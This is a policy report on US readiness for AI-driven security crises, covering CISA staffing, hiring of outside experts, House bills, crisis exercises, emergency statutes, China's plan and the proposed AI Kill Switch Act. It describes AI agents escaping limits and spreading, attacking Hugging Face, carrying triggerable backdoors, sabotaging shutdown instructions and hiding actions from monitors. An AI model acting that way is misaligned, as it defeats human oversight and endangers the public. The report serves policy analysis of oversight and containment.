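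Grants have been too small to change this. A 2021 law provided $1 billion over four years for state and local cybersecurity. Divided equally among the country's roughly 90,000 local governments, that would be about $11,000 each, which might pay for a new firewall but not for a technician. The PILLAR Act, a bill the House passed in November 2025, would renew the programme. Representative Andy Ogles, its Republican sponsor, argued that small and rural communities now face foreign governments as well as criminals (House Homeland Security Committee (2025)).

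CISA has too few local advisers to make up the difference. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, or an average of 1,000 per state. Congress set a minimum of one adviser per state. In an average state, a single adviser would need more than four years to spend one day at each water system, without visiting any hospitals.

Briefings reach more operators. Senator Elissa Slotkin said at LoSapio's hearing that CISA had identified a threat to water systems in July 2026 and sent staff to brief utilities and officials, including in Michigan. She said the 2027 budget request would cut the programme behind those briefings. LoSapio did not promise to keep it. An agency worried about AI-assisted attacks should probably make this programme among the last it cuts, because a small utility can't watch for such threats itself.

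### Hiring experts in days instead of months

Besides technicians at utilities, the country would need people in the federal government who understand how frontier models behave. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and partners, published by the Institute for Law & AI, examines whether agencies could bring in such people quickly. It uses seven crisis scenarios, described as plausible within two to five years, that cover defence, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In one, somebody remotely triggers a hidden backdoor in an AI system that runs infrastructure. In others, an AI agent escapes its limits and spreads across networks, or a military system misidentifies something and causes an accidental escalation.

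Most of the needed experts work outside government, according to a paper based on interviews with people in government, companies, universities and non-profit groups. The paper identifies three promising ways to hire them temporarily, each with a serious limit.

| Hiring route | Advantage | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The expert's employer and the government can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies, and so the main AI developers |
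| Expert or consultant appointment | Open to people from companies | They may not do work that regular employees already do |
| Schedule A appointment | Allows a wider range of work | Has no way to share costs, and federal pay is much lower |

Even these faster routes usually take three to six months. A Secret clearance takes several months, and the highest clearances can take more than a year. If an agency had started hiring an expert on 11 July 2026, when OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face, the expert would have started in October at the earliest. OpenAI had traced and contained its own agents long before then, so the government did not need to bring in extra experts. It might need to if the developer were unknown, foreign or unwilling to help.

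Pay and paperwork are not the only obstacles to bringing in AI experts for short periods. Many AI researchers in the United States are not citizens and cannot get a security clearance. Others own shares in AI companies, and selling them for a few weeks of public service makes little sense. An AI company may also refuse to lend its best people during a crisis because it needs them itself. Borrowing staff would be hardest if the company's own model had caused the crisis, because the people who knew the model best would have the greatest conflict of interest.

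The study makes six recommendations:

- list the AI security experts that agencies already employ
- create a national reserve of experts who have clearances and train together
- add crisis clauses to existing contracts, so that specialists are on call
- create a special hiring authority, or open the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to companies
- speed up clearances and review the rules on past drug use
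- hire and train managers who can recognise a qualified AI specialist

The authors think only the reserve might be enough by itself. Its members would keep their ordinary jobs and would get pay and legal protection similar to those of military reservists. The inventory should come first, though, because it is cheap and would show which experts the reserve needs to recruit.

Trump ordered something similar in June 2026. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), issued alongside the executive order on AI security, directs the Office of Personnel Management to create an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. Horizon describes this as a vetted pool of outside experts whom the government can call on when needed. Its usefulness will depend mainly on how many members hold a clearance before a crisis. The 250 people still waiting for clearances before joining CISA in September show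 that a long list of willing experts can include few who are ready to start.

Two other programmes bring technologists into government, but through planned placements. The US Tech Force, which places them in agencies for limited periods, hired nearly 500 engineers in less than a year. Horizon has started an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to place technical and policy experts in federal offices on a faster timetable. Both programmes can reduce everyday staff shortages and build a group of former officials who know how agencies work. Neither guarantees that someone can leave a job and join an emergency team the next day.

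Testing models also depends on having enough reviewers. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require the NSA to review the most powerful models within 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. If officials missed the deadline, the company could release its model anyway. This would protect companies from indefinite delay, but a staff shortage at the NSA could allow a dangerous model to be released before its review is finished.

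### The four House bills of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee introduced four bills on AI and cybersecurity. The table is based on accounts from ExecutiveGov and Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

| Bill and sponsor | What it would change | Effect on staffing |
|---|---|---|
| ROOT CAUSE Act, Morgan Luttrell | Creates a board in CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including those involving AI | Needs members and investigators |
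| AI INSIGHT Act, Matt Van Epps | Requires civilian agencies to identify, limit and monitor the AI agents on their networks | Adds work for every agency, and for CISA as adviser |
| SECURE IT Act, Andy Ogles | Writes into law DHS's existing role as lead agency for the information technology sector | Little direct change |
| BRIDGE AI Act, Vince Fong | Starts a CISA pilot to recruit AI specialists from laboratories, universities and companies | Could add experts |

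All four bills were introduced in late November. Sponsors must reintroduce any that have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. ROOT CAUSE may have the best chance of returning under the new Democratic majorities because a Democrat, Ritchie Torres, co-sponsors it.

The ROOT CAUSE board would restore an investigative capacity that the government gave up in January 2025, when DHS dismissed the members of its Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The new board would vote on which incidents to investigate, look for causes and recommend remedies. It could not regulate anyone or assign legal liability, which might make companies more candid. After an incident like the one involving Hugging Face, it could compare the developer's account with the victim's.

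The AI INSIGHT bill would help most with unauthorized AI agents inside government. Van Epps said agencies would be able to see each agent, give it only the access its task requires, monitor what it does and switch it off. The bill covers federal civilian systems, so it would not protect a county that buys the same product.

BRIDGE AI addresses the staff shortage most directly, but a pilot may face the same delays over clearances and conflicts of interest that the surge study describes. Congress should pass BRIDGE AI and fund the other bills at the same time. Otherwise, CISA's remaining specialists would have to staff the new board and advise every civilian agency on its AI agents.

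### Whether AI can make up for missing staff

LoSapio told senators that more money does not necessarily mean more security. One argument for a smaller CISA is that AI tools let each employee do more. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat who wants to rebuild the agency, accepts part of this argument. According to MeriTalk, he told a Washington forum that defenders could "turn the tables" if they deployed the best models faster than attackers.

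CISA officials say they already use AI for defence. The tools can speed up the search for software flaws, but fixing the flaws still takes longer than finding them.

Reported time savings from AI in office work are much smaller than CISA's staff losses. In a UK government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a normal working day. If CISA lost 27% of its workforce, each remaining employee would have to do about 37% more work to maintain the same output. A separate evaluation at the UK's Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved there had raised productivity.

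These trials used older models for general office tasks, so they may understate what current systems can do for a cyber agency. CISA could find out by giving the best tools to some of its teams and measuring whether they help operators fix more confirmed flaws, and fix them faster, than the other teams do. Until CISA has those results, the administration has no good basis for cutting hundreds of positions on the assumption that software will replace them.

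The gains will also differ from one kind of work to another, as the table illustrates.

| Position | Work that AI could speed up | Work that still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Scanning systems, ranking flaws, drafting alerts | Stopping a pump safely, installing parts, persuading owners to act |
| Crisis planning | Drafting exercises, checking contact details | Taking responsibility for a decision at night |
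| Early testing and reporting | Running tests, sorting incident reports | Judging disputed results and deciding whom to warn |
| General resilience | Predicting shortages, processing aid claims | Opening shelters, moving fuel, caring for patients |

Early testing could gain the most from automation, because much of the work already takes place on computers. General resilience would gain the least. For hardening, CISA could let software write more of its alerts and send the freed staff to utilities that don't know how to act on the alerts.

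## Whether plans and legal powers would hold in a crisis

In an AI crisis, even a fully staffed agency would have to agree with others on what was happening and know what the law allowed it to do. People who have rehearsed such crises struggled with both. Federal law lets agencies send aid, investigate and pressure companies, but no statute clearly lets anyone order an American developer or cloud company to stop an AI system because it is doing harm.

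### Rehearsals for the president's advisers

The think tank RAND has run hundreds of simulations of crises caused by advanced AI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person, though experts disagree on the definition. Rich Girven of RAND says the aim is to prepare for such crises, not to predict them.

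*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise in which 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. The players hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and recommend a response. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they have to decide again.

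Smith and colleagues describe four runs of a scenario about a cyberattack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of a scenario about a race with China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs of a scenario about a pandemic, with 119 participants.

| Scenario | What happens | What participants wanted | What divided or delayed them |
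|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year; a US company then says it has reached AGI and asks for government support | Often more investment and looser energy rules; some wanted an understanding with China | Whether the technical claims were true, and whether reaching AGI first gives a lasting advantage |
| Robot Insurgency | A cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles; a week later, investigators blame uncontrolled AI agents | Ways to shut down selected systems, backups, a response plan | Who was behind the attack |
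| Viral Uplift | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while others race to get similar weapons | Above all, better disease surveillance and early warning | Whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular groups |

In Two Moonshots, participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting lead wanted to act so fast that the government would have had to bypass its usual procedures. A plan that assumes an orderly chain of command may therefore break down first at the most senior level. Part of the surveillance that participants in Viral Uplift ranked highest already exists, but the administration has proposed deep cuts to the national wastewater surveillance system.

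### An attack of unknown origin

Robot Insurgency is the most useful of the three scenarios for homeland security agencies. In its first half, attackers take over vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. Participants who suspected China called the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. But the United States might want China in a broad coalition if terrorists were responsible, and would need its help within days to lock down networks if AI agents had acted alone. Washington could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first week about who was responsible could rule out the right response.

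Participants also suggested measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But all four groups doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, so they started from DHS's list of infrastructure sectors, which is far too broad to identify specific facilities to disconnect, such as individual pumping stations.

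One of the four groups noticed that the AI agents would probably have compromised telephone and internet networks too. The government might then be unable to reach the companies and allies it needed. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous. Some participants thought the scale of the threat justified it, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

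The participants wanted playbooks for public messages, contact with other governments, and the targeted shutdown of vulnerable infrastructure. They also wanted one for developing defensive AI during an attack, and rules of engagement for fighting an AI agent. By the second half, when the agents had spread around the world, many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. They concluded that most of the useful work has to happen before the crisis.

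Of the 50 members across the four groups, 17 were current or former officials. The rest were analysts, and in one group nine of the 12 participants were junior analysts. RAND invited people from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. Its list does not include DHS, although DHS would have to answer many of the questions the groups got stuck on.

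### Exercises with governments and lawmakers

In the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila, 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had publicly backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. Officials had no independent way to assess the model and relied on what its developer chose to tell them. They also lost time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis.

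In the exercise, acting against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. US officials could face a similar conflict, because federal agencies are customers of the companies they might have to restrain. In the second half of the exercise, an equally capable open model appeared with few safeguards, and pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer helped. A plan that consists mainly of calling the developer would fail once such a model appeared.

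CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise on 21 July 2026 in which members of two US House committees, including Homeland Security, responded to a simulated crisis over Taiwan. The lawmakers played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations played Beijing. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and cargo-scheduling software. The agent first disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days. When the lawmakers protected the main transport hubs, it also attacked the commercial software on which military shipments depend.

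The rules explain part of this result. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. If each side had 30 tokens (an invented figure) and the defenders put three on each target, an attacker who knew this could put six on each of five targets and win all five. The exercise is therefore better evidence that a thinly spread defence is easy to exploit than that an AI agent can predict Beijing's actions. CSIS wants CISA and other agencies to use such agents in their own exercises, which could expose weak assumptions even if the agents imitate real governments poorly.

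Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with CIGI, a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls its findings preliminary but urges governments to assess the most challenging scenarios immediately. In the United States, CISA held two exercises on AI security incidents with companies in 2024, then published a voluntary playbook in January 2025 for sharing information about such incidents.

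### What a two-hour exercise can test

An exercise can show which facts officials ask for, which decisions they disagree about and which tools they wrongly assume they have. It is weak evidence about how likely a scenario is or how an AI system would behave, because the designers decide both. RAND's team chose to emphasise loss of control and told participants that the agents had already spread worldwide, which partly explains the participants' pessimism.

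A single run can also miss something important. Only one of the four Robot Insurgency groups raised the problem of compromised communications. If one group in four notices a problem, a single run has a 75% chance of missing it, and an agency would need 11 runs for a 95% chance of catching it. Two-hour exercises are short enough to repeat that often, preferably with people from DHS and the states.

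Agencies need drills, not just discussions, to test whether anyone can carry out a decision. An agency could call the developer's emergency contact at three in the morning, or time how long a cloud company takes to isolate a test customer on request. Agencies also have to act on what they learn. In 2019 the health department rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion and found that agencies were unsure who was in charge. The agencies still hadn't resolved this when COVID-19 arrived a few months later.

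### The federal response plans

A federal official would probably turn first to the National Response Framework, which describes how agencies work together in any disaster. Its 2019 edition groups federal help into 15 support functions, including communications, energy, and public health. If an AI agent caused a blackout, agencies could use the framework to determine who brings generators and who coordinates with the power companies. But it gives agencies no new legal authority, so it doesn't establish who may legally stop the agent.

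The National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016 fits the early hours of a crisis better. Under the plan, the FBI leads in investigating the attacker, DHS leads in helping the victim, and the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. For a serious incident, the agencies form a joint coordination group. In December 2024, CISA published a draft update for comment.

Under this plan, the July break-in would have counted as a cyber incident at Hugging Face. The FBI would have looked for the attacker, and CISA could have offered to help the company. But the plan assigns no role to a developer whose own software carries out the attack, even though that developer may be the only one able to stop it. The plan relies on cooperation and does not let CISA take over a company's network or order a cloud provider to disconnect a customer.

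The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, says no federal plan covers an AI system crossing a dangerous capability threshold. Both plans respond to damage or a clear threat of it. If tests show that a model can design a pathogen but nobody has misused it yet, neither plan would clearly take effect.

### What the statutes allow

Plans depend on powers granted by statute. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. A president who ordered a data centre to shut down would face the same objection. The table lists the laws officials would most likely consider.

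| Law | What it offers in an AI incident | Could it stop a system? |
|---|---|---|
| Stafford Act | Money, supplies and federal staff for states | No |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for government orders; duties to provide information | Doubtful |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocks dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Only with a foreign connection |
| Export control law | Restricts foreign access to a model | Indirectly, if the developer withdraws the model |
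| Communications Act, section 706 | Lets the president close wire communication facilities when there is a state or threat of war | Doubtful for a data centre |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | Lets the energy secretary order emergency measures to protect the grid | Only measures that protect the grid |
| Search warrants | Let the FBI seize machines or, in some cases, remove harmful software remotely | Yes, if a judge finds enough evidence of a crime |

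Under the Stafford Act, a major disaster means a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. A blackout caused by software would probably not qualify unless it led to one of these. The president could instead declare an "emergency", which the act defines much more loosely but which brings less aid. Spending on one emergency is limited to $5 million, although the president can exceed the limit and report to Congress. A governor normally has to ask for help first, so governors should have a draft request ready that describes the damage and does not depend on knowing its cause.

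The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require a company to fill government orders before others. Its definition of national defence now includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agency could use the act to get computing power for investigators. The act also protects companies from liability for obeying. It is less suited to taking computers away from a harmful system, because Congress wrote it to increase the supply of goods. A government lawyer might argue that the power to allocate facilities covers this, but a judge might well reject that reading.

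The Defense Production Act is more useful for getting information. President Biden relied on it in 2023 when he required developers to report their safety tests, so a president could restore that requirement without a new law. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so an AI plan that relies on them needs a lawyer to confirm they are still in force.

The emergency economic powers apply only to a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. They could help against a foreign group that rents American computers to run a harmful agent. In January 2021 Trump used them to order the Commerce Department to write rules that would let it bar foreign customers from US cloud services, but the department had not finished them when Biden left office. The powers would not cover an American company's agent that escaped from an American test. They also do not extend to "informational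 materials", which is partly why judges blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. A company could try the same argument for a model that produces text.

A warrant may be the most practical tool in the first days. In April 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to delete hackers' hidden access programs from hundreds of private computers running Microsoft's email software. It could try to delete copies of an AI agent from hacked machines the same way. But a warrant requires evidence of a crime, which may be hard to find if nobody directed the agent.

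The electricity law is the closest thing to a model for a stop order. In 2015, Congress gave the energy secretary the power to issue emergency orders once the president declares a grid emergency in writing. Each order lasts at most 15 days unless the secretary renews it. But the cyber part of the law's definition of a grid emergency requires a "malicious act", so it may not cover an AI agent that damages the grid without anyone intending harm.

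### China's plan for AI emergencies

China has gone further than the United States in naming AI as a hazard. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Two months later, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed systems to monitor AI risks, give early warning and respond to emergencies.

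China's emergency law has four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, rescue, and rebuilding. In September 2025 a national standards committee applied these phases to AI in a guide for companies that offer generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. It covers AI-generated cyberattacks and models with hidden backdoors, and recommends automatic monitoring of what users enter and what the model produces. Providers are supposed to prepare before an incident, act quickly during it and review their response afterwards.

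The guide is not binding, but other Chinese rules are. Companies must register their models and pass a security assessment before offering the public generative AI that could influence public opinion. The same rules let regulators suspend a service for serious violations. China's cybersecurity law also lets the authorities, with the central government's approval, restrict network communications in a particular area in response to a major security incident. Chinese officials would therefore have less need than U.S. officials to search old statutes for a power to act.

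It is much less clear how well any of this would work, because the evidence consists mostly of published rules. It is uncertain whether officials have ever activated the national plan for an AI incident. Zhang and colleagues say that measures for preventing catastrophes during research and development are underdeveloped, and that current rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend that regulators require developers to test for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to safety measures for each level of ability.

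China also shows the danger of broad powers. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the authorities cut off most of the region's internet access for about ten months. The United States could include AI in its national plan and use four levels of severity, as China does, without adopting the power to cut communications.

### Rehearsing existing powers or adding new ones

People who think existing powers are enough can point to two events in 2026. OpenAI contained its own agents without being ordered to. The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 when the government worried about them, according to a statement by two House members reported in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. If they are right, officials mainly need to practise with the companies and learn which existing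 law fits which case.

Those two members, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, drew the opposite conclusion. Their AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July, would let DHS order a developer to slow or stop a system. According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu argues that AI companies have no legal duty to maintain a way to shut down their systems.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Secretary of Homeland Security would issue orders under the act through CISA, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary could issue one if an AI system sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitors or pursues a goal its developer never intended. Unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also qualify. Any order would have to be proportionate, so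 DHS might first have a company limit access or disable one ability. The company would carry out the order itself, and DHS would get no direct access to its servers.

The fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earn at least $500 million a year. At $20 million a day, the fines would equal that minimum annual revenue in 25 days.

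The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents during structured tests and systems that a company does not offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The second exclusion could also apply to an unreleased model found running on rented computers. Even if DHS could give the developer an order, only the cloud company could switch the machines off. The bill would also do little about attackers who run a free Chinese model on their own equipment.

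Critics doubt that DHS could use the power well. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to resolve an intrusion immediately with such a law, and more likely to misuse it. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. His doubt about speed is reasonable, since CISA has lost many of the people who would have to judge whether a system was hiding its actions. His fear of misuse is a reason for strict limits, and the bill's list of grounds for an order is already more specific than some rival proposals. California's November recommendations and the outline of a federal SAFE AI Act propose emergency shutdown powers, but Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that neither specifies what evidence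 would justify an order.

Rehearsing a shutdown is probably enough preparation when officials know who runs an AI system and the company cooperates. A rehearsal would also show whether the shutdown works and which hospitals or utilities would lose services they depend on. But it can't give officials authority over an owner who refuses to cooperate, or over a cloud company whose customer has disappeared. For those cases, the government needs a narrow new power over whoever controls the machines, whether or not they built the model.

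The duty to keep a working shutdown mechanism may matter more than the power to order its use, because a cooperative company would use a tested mechanism without being ordered to, and an order achieves little if the company has no working mechanism. Congress could pass the duty separately from the power and extend it to cloud companies and to internal tests, where the July incident began.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, and he can reintroduce it afterwards as a member of the House Democratic leadership. DHS would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules. If the bill became law on the session's last day, companies might have no duty to keep a shutdown mechanism until April 2027.
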